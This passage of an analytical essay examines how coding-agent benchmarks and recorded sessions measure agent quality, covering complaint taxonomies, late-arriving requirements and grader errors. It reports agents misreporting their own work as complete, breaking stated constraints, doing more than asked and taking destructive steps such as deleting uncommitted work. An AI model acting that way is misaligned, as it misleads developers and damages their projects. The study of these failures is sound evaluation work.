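In recorded sessions, the complaints come from people who wanted the software, while a simulated user raises points an evaluator gave it. Researchers can trace what each person asked for, when they asked and what they objected to, but they can't rerun the same session with a clearer request.

### Who is in the recordings

Several of the benchmarks above draw on *SWE-chat*, a collection of recorded coding sessions that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues first released in April 2026. Developers contribute by installing a logging tool from Entire.io that saves their sessions with Claude Code, Codex and other agents to their public GitHub repositories. By September the collection had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with over 229,000 user messages. The tool also records who wrote each line of code that the developer committed,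 or saved to the project's history.

Baumann and colleagues label a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines. Vibe coding made up 41% of sessions overall, and its share rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. The label depends only on who wrote the code, so users in these sessions may still have read it. In Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their messages, and the rate was much the same in vibe-coding sessions as in others.

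The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. More questions would not necessarily have prevented most of the corrections, since many were about bugs. The 3% figure may be too low. Baumann and colleagues illustrate such a stop with Claude Code's question tool, and if they counted only uses of that tool, they missed questions asked in ordinary replies. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a much higher share.

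Users often interrupted agents just after they had made a plan. Presenting a finished plan accounted for 0.1% of the agents' actions overall, but 14.7% of their last actions before an interruption. This is partly expected, because a plan invites the user to approve or reject it. Still, catching a mistake in the plan takes only a minute of reading and saves the user from having to get the finished program rebuilt.

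The collection includes few people who, like Ana, cannot code. Its contributors are early users of a tool for tracking changes to code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository.

Failed sessions are also underrepresented, because the tool saves nothing if the developer abandons the agent's work. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. If abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would be 58.6.

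### Seven kinds of complaint

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at what developers complained about in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from the first months of SWE-chat and 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories from Cursor and other coding tools.

The study defines misalignment as a mismatch between what the developer instructed or intended and what the agent did, and counts it only if the developer visibly objected or corrected the agent. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed the episodes, with quotations as evidence. A second pass removed nearly half of the 29,896 candidates, often because the model had flagged something that the developer never complained about. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of that sample to be genuine.

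| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a stated constraint | 38.3% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread the developer's intent | 27.0% | Built the wrong kind of page navigation |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Declared a feature complete that failed at first use |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong answer |
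| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed old settings for errors in the current files |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | Changed a presentation when asked a question about it |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | Used syntax that the developer's system did not accept |

The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of the episodes fit more than one description.

In one session, the agent misread an ambiguous request. A developer building a page of popular memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed to add pagination and built a page that loads more memes as the user scrolls. The developer, who had apparently expected page controls, asked, "how do i navigate to the next page!?" The agent answered that there was no need to, because the page already had infinite scroll. The agent's reading was reasonable, but it could have avoided the confusion by asking what the developer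 wanted or describing what it was about to build.

Doing more than the developer asked can also be a misreading. In the presentation episode, a developer asked, "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent assumed that landscape was a mistake and changed the proportions of the document, but the developer wanted every slide in landscape. Nothing was missing from that request, which only needed an answer. About 39% of the episodes of overreach also involved misread intent. Counting each episode once, the two categories cover

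27.0% + 10.2% − (0.39 × 10.2%) ≈ 33%

or about a third of all episodes.

### How much vague requests explain

Tang and colleagues trace 44% of the misreadings to an underspecified instruction, but only 15% of all episodes. The most common cause, at 36% of all episodes, was the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. They could not determine a cause from the logs for another 27%.

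The 38% is a share of complaints, while AM-Bench's 98.7% is the share of runs in which agents complied with stated limits. Both figures can hold, because broken constraints could be the most common complaint even if agents obeyed nearly every constraint. The developers' constraints were also more varied. Some concerned how the agent should work, such as not asking for confirmation or not marking tasks as done without approval, and agents had to remember them through long conversations.

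The line between stated and implied requirements is also less clear than the table suggests. In one example of a broken constraint, an agent changed an app's login system and destroyed its users' accounts. The researchers say the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss of data became visible. That makes the requirement an implied one, although the category is defined as covering explicit requirements.

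The causes are the least certain part of the analysis. GPT-5.4's cause labels matched the experts' final labels 72% of the time, and the two experts had initially agreed with each other only 65% of the time. Nobody controlled the prompts either, so developers who wrote vague requests may have had different skills, tasks and agents from those who wrote detailed ones. The recordings therefore can't show how many misreadings a clearer request would have prevented.

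### What the failures cost

In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost time or trust but the project was not damaged. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build, and only 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those 11, the agent rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work.

Only 9.3% of episodes had a visible resolution, probably because users report failures more often than they confirm that something now works. In 91.5% of those cases, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. Tang and colleagues see this as evidence that safety depends on developers' oversight. But the result is partly due to how they define an episode, because a mistake that the agent noticed and fixed before the developer complained would usually not be counted.

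The types of problem also varied by tool. In code editors, faulty code accounted for 23% of episodes and broken constraints for 32%. On the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger jobs, the shares were 8% and 49%. Command-line agents were also more likely to cause damage outside the code, for example by deploying the wrong page.

Episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, probably partly because agents improved. Another likely reason is that the later data had a larger share of command-line sessions, which averaged 0.051 episodes per message, compared with 0.132 in editors.

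The mix of complaints also changed, with broken constraints and misreported work growing as a share of episodes while misdiagnoses, overreach and faulty code shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards code that passes tests, whereas obeying constraints and reporting honestly are harder to measure and therefore harder to reward. The share of misread intent showed no significant trend within either type of tool. Because the overall rate was falling, a problem could grow as a share without becoming more frequent.

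### Faults that nobody complains about

Developers can object only to faults they notice. Someone would probably complain if Ana's page charged Cleo and Dan a single share. But if the page let strangers read the group's debts, no one would object during the session, so by this definition the agent would have done nothing wrong.

Baumann and colleagues found signs of such hidden faults. They ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for known security weaknesses, before and after each commit. Vibe-coding commits introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people had written all the code and 0.15 when the two had shared the work. The three groups of commits may come from different kinds of software, so agents may not have caused the gap. Users corrected the agent about equally often in all three groups, so the rate of complaints didn't reflect the difference.

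Developers also notice some faults but don't report them, because a small bug is quicker to fix in the editor than to describe. This probably makes faulty code look less common than it is. Developers are more likely to send a message about a broken constraint.

How a study defines a complaint can greatly change the count. Baumann and colleagues' 46% is about nine times the 0.051 episodes per message that Tang and colleagues found on the command line, although the two sets of sessions overlap. Several messages can belong to one episode, and Tang and colleagues discarded doubtful cases. Baumann and colleagues also count messages that supply missing information as corrections, and many users hadn't mentioned everything yet.

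### When developers state their requirements

Lu and colleagues traced when those requirements arrived. Their method, SessionFarmer (November 2026), starts from sessions and commits that may be only loosely connected, since a developer might have an unrelated conversation open while saving code. A language model discards the unrelated conversations and groups the rest into pieces of work, each with a single goal. Another model then lists all the requirements for each piece and cites the messages that support each requirement. The method turned 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat into the 242 tasks of a benchmark called CropChat.

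Counting a smaller set of company projects, 87.6% of tasks depended on later messages. A single late detail was enough for a task to count, so this doesn't mean that most requirements came late. To measure how much did, the researchers ran another experiment in which a model wrote the requirements from only part of the record, then checked how many items on a separate reference list it had covered.

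| What the model could read | Work spread over several sessions (34 tasks) | Work in one session (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 26% | 49% |
| First session | 54% | 78% |
| Full record | 75% | 78% |

Even the full record scores below 100%, partly because the grading was strict about incomplete wording and partly because the reference list included requests that weren't about changing code. It is therefore fairer to compare the first message with the full record than with 100%. The first message supplied about a third as many requirements as the full record in tasks spread over several sessions (26% versus 75%), and nearly two thirds as many in tasks done in one session (49% versus 78%). The single-session figure is closer to the usual case, since only 14% of CropChat's tasks involve several sessions.

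An agent couldn't have obtained all the later requirements by asking better questions at the start. Lu and colleagues classified what developers did in the 40 later sessions of the longer tasks. Of the roles they assigned, 37% were adding new behaviour, 28% were changing or replacing an earlier requirement and 18% were clarifying a condition. A developer who replaced a requirement after seeing the result might still have given the original requirement if asked at the start.

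These proportions apply to fairly substantial work, because Lu and colleagues kept only tasks that changed between 100 and 5,000 lines. A request to correct a typo is more likely to be complete in one message.

### A complete statement made from an incomplete one

CropChat replaces the conversation with one statement, averaging 374 words, of every requirement still in force at the end, so agents do not have to deal with this gradual disclosure. SWE-Together keeps the conversation by simulating the developer.

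Suppose Ana had asked for bill splitting and a spending chart, explained the rule about couples in her eighth message, and dropped the chart the following day. CropChat's version would include the rule and leave out the chart, so the agent would not have to notice that a rule was missing, ask about it, or adapt when Ana changed her mind.

CropChat's scores therefore measure how well agents carry out a long list of real requirements, not how they handle ambiguity. The table gives each model's result in the harness where its pass@1 was highest.

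| Model and harness | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 in Codex | 39.3% | 57.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex | 26.4% | 37.6% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 25.2% | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| GLM-5.2 in Codex | 24.3% | 34.9% | 14.1% |

The four models, none of them among the strongest of late 2026, failed most of the tasks even though they were given the requirements. Some correct solutions may have been counted as failures, since an audit found that the tests still rejected some of them. Solutions also had to meet a code quality standard, but only 2.1% of those that passed the tests fell short of it. Agents did worse on tasks with longer statements and larger changes. They would probably score even lower if they first had to find out what the developer wanted, but CropChat doesn't test this.

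### CursorBench and the meaning of "ambiguous"

Cursor, which makes a coding tool with built-in agents, takes the opposite approach and keeps the developers' short requests. It describes its benchmark, CursorBench, as "ambiguous, multi-file tasks from real Cursor sessions". The sessions come from its own engineers. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that a tool traces committed code back to the request that produced it, which gives evaluators a prompt and a working solution. AI agents grade the results, because a short request can have many valid solutions. The company replaces or adds tasks every few months.

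Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median prompt length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench.

But a short prompt isn't necessarily underspecified. In one task, an engineer reports that the second and third attempts at an operation succeeded, yet the program still ended with the error "failed after 3 attempts". The request links to the code and the logs. The cause is hard to find because a build tool had introduced a bug that carried an old error over from one attempt to the next. Still, the engineer clearly wants the program to stop reporting failure after the operation has succeeded.

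Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional interview with a Cursor engineer, describes two more tasks. One is an error trace followed by the word "fix", where the goal is again fairly clear. In the other, the user blames the wrong part of the program, so the request is mistaken rather than vague. It is meant to test whether the agent will question the user. All three examples test diagnosis more than the ability to choose between several things a user might want.

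Cursor separately evaluates how models handle ambiguous prompts, and in version 4.0 it added problems on "intent understanding" to CursorBench. The public score combines those problems with refactoring, investigation and other work, so a high score doesn't show that a model is good at interpreting vague requests.

On Cursor's leaderboard for version 4.1, as it stood on 1 December 2026, Gemini 4 Neon was in first place. Each model appears at several levels of reasoning effort, and these are the best results for some of them:

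| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 65.4% | $10.67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 61.5% | $8.52 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 61.3% | $48.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58.1% | $11.88 |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 48.6% | $10.19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | 48.4% | $1.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 40.9% | $7.60 |

Cursor warns that small differences in scores may be due to chance. Outsiders can't run the tasks themselves to check the scores. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) describes the results as not independently reproducible, and the research group Epoch AI copies its figures from Cursor's leaderboard.

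### When the evaluator has a model of its own

Cursor also sells models called Composer and has ranked them on CursorBench. In March 2026, Composer 2 scored 61.3%, behind GPT-5.4 at 63.9% but ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test that Cursor ran in the same harness, Opus 4.6 scored higher than Composer 2, 75.8% to 73.7%. Cursor had trained Composer on tasks meant to resemble real Cursor sessions, using the same tools. Customers may want that specialisation, but it gives Composer an advantage on CursorBench even if Cursor never trained it on the test tasks.

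Composer did less well in later results. In July, Composer 2.5 scored 56.1% on version 3.2, where the leader had 70.5%. On the harder version 4.0 it scored 27.7%, against 57.8% for the leader on Cursor's table. Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort dropped almost as far, from 56.9% to 30.8%, so Composer's fall alone is not evidence that the earlier tasks had favoured it. The December leaderboard lists no Composer model.

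Cursor used private code to keep the tasks out of models' training data, but this has failed at least once. On the July leaderboard, Cursor disclosed that Grok 4.5 had an advantage of unknown size because its training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code. Grok 4.5 scored 66.7%, level with Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, and cost less than half as much.

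## How far the scores can be trusted

The results of a short request are hard to grade because many different solutions can be valid. Suppose a hidden test of Ana's bill-splitting page records a repayment by clicking a button labelled "Settle up". A page that works but labels the button "Record payment" will fail. If the evaluator loosens the test to check only that another page loads after the click, a page that loses the repayment can pass.

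Failing a correct program is a false rejection, and passing a faulty one is a false acceptance. Suppose agents build 100 versions of the page, 40 of them correct:

| Test | 40 correct pages | 60 faulty pages | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Rejects 20 (50%) | Accepts 3 (5%) | 23% |
| Lenient | Rejects 2 (5%) | Accepts 24 (40%) | 62% |
| In between | Rejects 12 (30%) | Accepts 12 (20%) | 40% |

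The last test gives exactly the right score, although 24 of its 100 verdicts are wrong. A grader can therefore be accurate on average and still misjudge many individual cases.

### Tests written for one solution

Tests borrowed from real projects are often too strict, because a programmer wrote them to check one particular change. The audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covered 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. In 35.5% of those audited, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem never mentioned, so a solution that used any other name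 failed at once. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features missing from the description.

Tests like these favour models whose training data included the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter that the task did not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A model without that memory could have written an equally good solution and still failed the test.

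OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. Its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Meanwhile, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Solving every sound task would give a score of only about 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must also pass at least about a third of the broken tasks. Some of those are easy to pass because their tests check too little. Models may pass others from memory or by a lucky guess.

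### Breaking a solution on purpose

For CropChat, Lu and colleagues had a language model write new tests and then looked for both kinds of error. To find false acceptances, they had another model produce up to five "mutants" of the reference solution, each breaking one requirement. The tests had to accept the reference solution and reject every mutant. The test-writing model never saw the mutants' code. If a mutant passed the tests, the model was told only which requirement the mutant broke, when the fault appeared and what went wrong.

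The first usable sets of tests missed 271 of 1,307 mutants, about a fifth. In one task, a server had a list of permitted internet addresses. An empty list should admit everyone, while a list containing only ranges of addresses should block any address outside those ranges. A mutant with one changed symbol admitted everyone in both cases. The first tests missed the fault because they included only lists that mixed ranges with single addresses. The next version added a test for lists containing only ranges.

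Lu and colleagues checked for false rejections with a blind solver, a model that attempts the task without seeing the reference solution or the tests. The test writer read the solver's program and judged whether it met the requirements. If this judgment differed from the test results, the test writer revised the tests, which then had to catch all the mutants again. Lu and colleagues dropped tasks whose tests could not meet these conditions within a fixed number of revisions.

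The researchers then audited 30 tasks whose tests this process had changed. GPT-5.6 Terra had attempted each task three times. GPT-6 Astra judged 50 of the 90 solutions correct and 37 faulty, and the researchers left out the other three, which were unclear.

| Tests | Correct solutions rejected | Faulty solutions accepted | Share passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 34 of 50 (68.0%) | 3 of 37 (8.1%) | 21.8% |
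| After refinement | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 9 of 37 (24.3%) | 48.3% |

The true share was 57.5% by GPT-6 Astra's judgment. Refinement halved false rejections and tripled false acceptances, and total wrong verdicts fell from 37 to 26. For solutions by GPT-5.5, false rejections fell from 80.9% to 48.9% and false acceptances rose from 12.5% to 30.0%.

Errors on this scale also compress the differences between agents. If c is the share of an agent's solutions that are correct, the refined tests would give it a score of

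0.66c + 0.243(1 − c)

An agent that was always right would score 66%, and one that always submitted plausible but faulty work would score 24%. The tests reject some correct work and accept some faulty work, and these errors cancel out when an agent is right about 42% of the time. Scores are too high for agents that are right less often than that and too low for those that are right more often.

Those figures shouldn't be applied to all of CropChat. Lu and colleagues chose the 30 tasks because their first tests had needed changing, and the tests for the other 212 may be better. The verdicts treated as correct also came from a model, which can be wrong. But false rejections were also common when Lu and colleagues ran the same agent on samples from two other benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro's official tests rejected 32.5% of the agent's correct solutions and accepted 40.0% of its faulty ones, while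 DeepSWE's rejected 27.8% and accepted 19.7%.

### Graders that use the application

A whole application can be designed in even more ways. Krishnan says that Vals AI first considered ordinary code tests for Vibe Code Bench, but those require the evaluator to know the code's structure in advance. Specifying that structure in the requests would have made them unlike what a real user would write. The company instead chose a browser evaluator, which doesn't tie the test to one design but may misjudge what the browser shows.

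To find out how often this happened, Tran and colleagues had three models build six applications each. The 18 applications had 1,401 steps to test. Two people from a pool of three tried each application without knowing which model had built it, and four models tested the same steps.

| Grader | Agreement with the human reviewers |
|---|---|
| Another human reviewer | 88.6% to 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% |
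| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.1% |

Tossing a coin for each step would give about 50% agreement, so GPT-5.2 must have erred mostly in one direction, perhaps by marking working steps as failed. It cost 9 cents per workflow, compared with $1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it may have stopped testing early. GPT-5.2 was also one of the best models at building the applications, so an evaluator can't assume that a model that builds well will also test well.

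Even the best automated grader disagreed with people on about one step in seven. If every disagreement were a random rejection of a working step, a perfect application would pass only about 60% of its ten-step workflows, although the benchmark allows one failed step in ten:

0.864¹⁰ + 10 × 0.136 × 0.864⁹ ≈ 0.60

The best models now score over 90%, so unless Vals AI has changed its grader, the disagreements must be concentrated elsewhere, such as on faulty applications or unclear steps. Some were the reviewers' mistakes. Krishnan found that the automated tester was often more persistent than people and correctly passed features they had missed. Vals AI based its 90% pass mark on how often human testers agreed with each other.

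ViBench's grader appears far more accurate. Zhong and colleagues report 99% agreement with human experts over 1,082 steps, or about 11 disagreements. No two people in Vibe Code Bench's study agreed that often, which suggests that the two studies gave their experts different tasks. For example, people who see a grader's verdict before checking it will probably agree with it more often than people who test the application independently.

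The steps may also have been easier to judge. If 95 of 100 steps plainly work, a grader that passes every step will agree with people at least 95% of the time. A fair comparison would also report how many of the faulty steps each grader caught.

Better tools could also explain part of the difference. According to ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), a summary of Replit's account of its evaluations, ViBench's grader controls the browser by writing code and works out step by step how each application is built. It can simulate a lost internet connection or handle files, which is hard to do by clicking alone. But only a study that ran both graders on the same applications could show which is more accurate.

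Both benchmarks at least give the grader a fixed list of things to test. *WebTestBench* (2026) instead gives a testing agent the user's request and the finished application, and has it write its own checklist and then carry it out. An agent testing Ana's page this way could perform every check correctly and still miss that strangers can read the debts, because its checklist didn't include logging out. ZenML likewise warns that a grader and a builder with similar abilities may both overlook the same thing.

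Broader judgments are harder to automate. *WebDevJudge* (2025) compared models' verdicts with people's preferences between pairs of web applications and concluded that the models could not yet replace human evaluation. Choosing the better of two applications means weighing their strengths and faults, whereas Vibe Code Bench's grader only has to decide whether one step worked. Islam and colleagues avoid the problem in VibeSWEBench by using tests that people have checked instead of a model grader, though such tests can still be too strict or too lenient.

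### Turning verdicts into a score

As *JoyFrontBench* (2026) points out, the way an evaluator combines individual verdicts determines what the final score represents. Suppose a grader tests four ten-step workflows on Ana's page and finds one failed step in each. The same 40 verdicts could produce any of these scores:

| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of steps that work | 90% |
| Share of workflows with at least 90% of steps working | 100% |
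| Share of workflows with every step working | 0% |

These rules count every failed step equally. A missing confirmation message counts as much as a wrong balance, though a wrong balance makes the page useless for settling up. *JoyFrontBench* therefore separately checks whether an application meets all its core goals.

### Luck in building and luck in grading

An agent rarely writes the same program twice, so its score would change from run to run even with a perfect grader. Tran and colleagues measured how much of the variation came from building and how much from grading. They had three models each build the same six applications five times, and graded each version once. They also took one set of applications from each model and graded it five times.

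| Model | Average over five rebuilds | Average over five regradings of one set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% ± 3.5 | 37.6% ± 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% ± 4.0 | 51.3% ± 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.7% ± 5.0 | 45.7% ± 3.0 |

The figures after the ± are standard errors, which show how uncertain each average is. Squaring them gives variances, so Tran and colleagues attribute 3.47² ÷ (3.47² + 0.99²) = 92.5% of the variation in Gemini's scores to building. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share was 73.5%. These shares are slightly too high because each rebuilt application was also graded once, so its score includes random variation from grading.

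Gemini's two averages also show that a single lucky set of applications can inflate a score. The set that Tran and colleagues graded repeatedly scored nearly twice as high as a typical rebuild, and regrading could not reveal this. Luck matters less in the full test, which has 50 applications instead of six, but the top score of 61.8% still had a standard error of 4.7 points. Small differences between regradings are also weak evidence of accuracy, because a grader can be consistently wrong.

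Running every task several times shows how far an agent's results depend on luck. If an agent has a chance p of solving a task and its attempts are independent, then over k attempts

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

Real agents are neither as erratic nor as consistent as AM-Bench's two hypothetical ones, as Kimi K3's results on CropChat in the Codex harness show:

| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
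|---|---|---|---|
| If every task had the same 39.3% chance | 39.3% | 77.6% | 6.1% |
| If it always solved some tasks and never the rest | 39.3% | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Observed by Lu and colleagues | 39.3% | 57.3% | 23.8% |

The observed figures are about halfway between the two. Across all 12 combinations of model and harness, tasks failed on all three attempts 60.9% of the time, succeeded on all three 16.2% of the time, and had mixed results the rest of the time.

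Grading errors can inflate pass@3 when tests accept faulty work and lower pass^3 when they reject correct work. Suppose an agent makes three faulty attempts and the tests accept faulty work at the audited rate of 24.3%. If the errors were independent, at least one attempt would pass 57% of the time (1 − 0.757³), and the task would count as solved under pass@3. An agent with three correct attempts, each accepted 66% of the time, would get credit under pass^3 only 29% of the time (0.66³). The real effects are probably smaller because the same tests grade all three attempts, so errors tend to recur.

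The choice of harness affects some models' scores more than others, and more runs can't remove that effect. On CropChat, changing the harness changed the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra by only about one point. Kimi K3 scored 8.4 points lower with a harness called Pi than with Codex, and the share of its runs that hit the 45-minute limit rose from 6.1% to 12.7%. The gap might have been smaller with a longer limit.

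### Asking people which result they prefer

A vibe coder may care about things that no test covers. Krishnan noticed that most of the applications built by Qwen and GLM models had no visual styling, even when they scored about as well as more attractive ones. Vibe Code Bench doesn't grade appearance, so its scores didn't reflect this. *Research Update* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, suggests more broadly that AI systems may be much better at work that a program can grade, in which case test scores would exaggerate how useful they are. METR suggested this as one reason why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks that take people about an hour while AI tools slowed developers down in its trial.

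One alternative is to ask people, as in head-to-head arenas such as LMArena, where a user submits a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings using chess's Elo system, in which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%. Nobody has to write a reference specification, so an unexpected but valid design can win, and voters can favor answers that meet wishes they never put into words.

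In *SWE-IF*, first released as *Vibe Checker*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked what these votes reflect. They suspected that people value both whether the code works and how well the model follows instructions about it. They derived 30 instructions, each of which a program can verify, from more than 800 rules used by an automatic style checker and a few rules of their own. One limits line length, and another limits the number of branches in a function.

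They added five such instructions to each of 2,195 programming problems and tested 31 models. None of the instructions changed what the program should do, yet the models' average success on the ordinary tests fell. On the more practical set of problems, it fell by 5.8% of its original value when the instructions came all at once and by 9.3% when they came one at a time. Models also often failed to follow several instructions together. With all five in one prompt, the best model on that set followed them all on only 46.75% of problems.

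The researchers then compared the results with ratings from LMArena's coding section, which had over 800,000 votes. They combined instruction-following (IF) and success on the original problems (Func) into a single score:

α × IF + (1 − α) × Func

With a weight of α = 0.4 on instruction-following, Claude 4 Opus scores 0.4 × 88.8 + 0.6 × 51.1 = 66.1 on the practical problems, just ahead of o4 mini at 65.3, although o4 mini passed slightly more of the functional tests. That weight gave the closest linear match to the ratings, but a weight of 0.7 best matched their ordering of the models.

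Zhong, Zhou and colleagues conclude that preference reflects a mixture of instruction-following and test results. Their evidence is that the best mixture matched the ratings clearly better than either measure alone. It could not have done worse, because they chose the mixing weight α after seeing the ratings and could have set it to 0 or 1. The result is also only a correlation across 31 models, and newer models may be better at following instructions, passing tests and winning votes for separate reasons. Taken alone, instruction-following matched the ratings better than test results did on practical problems but worse on contest problems.

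The results also apply more to programmers than to people like Ana, who would never notice a long line of code. And because the added instructions were explicit, the experiment didn't test whether models infer what a prompt leaves out.

Programmers' choices can differ sharply from test scores. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues note that rankings from Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between two pieces of suggested code, correlated weakly or negatively with results on popular functional tests. That could mean the tests miss what programmers value, or that programmers choose code without checking whether it works.

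A vote also can't reflect a fault that the voter doesn't see. Ana might choose the more attractive version of her page, then discover a week later that it had lost the repayments. Elo ratings are relative, so they show which model people prefer but not whether its software is good enough to use. If two versions of Ana's page both expose the group's debts, one of them still wins. Because voters bring their own requests, a ranking depends on who takes part and what they ask for.

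According to ZenML, Replit gives different versions of its agent to different customers and compares whether they continue, how they feel about it and whether they publish anything. Some changes that looked promising in controlled tests made real users' behaviour worse. These measures can be ambiguous too, since a longer session might mean either that the agent did more useful work or that it got stuck.

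### A checklist for reading a score

Five questions help to show what a vibe-coding score measures. The table answers them for three scores from earlier sections:

| | GPT-5.3-Codex on Vibe Code Bench: 61.8% | Kimi K3 on CropChat: 39.3% | Average on AM-Bench with the goal missing: 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the prompt withhold? | Little that the tests check | Little that the tests check | What the user wanted |
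| Could the agent ask? | No | No | Yes, but nobody answered |
| Who or what graded the work? | A browser agent that agreed with people on 86% of steps | Tests written by a model, and a model that judged code quality | Checks of the output and the action log |
| How many runs? | One for each of 50 applications | Three for each of 242 tasks | Three for each of 48 tasks, with 20 combinations of model and harness |
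| Which harness? | OpenHands | Codex | An average over four |
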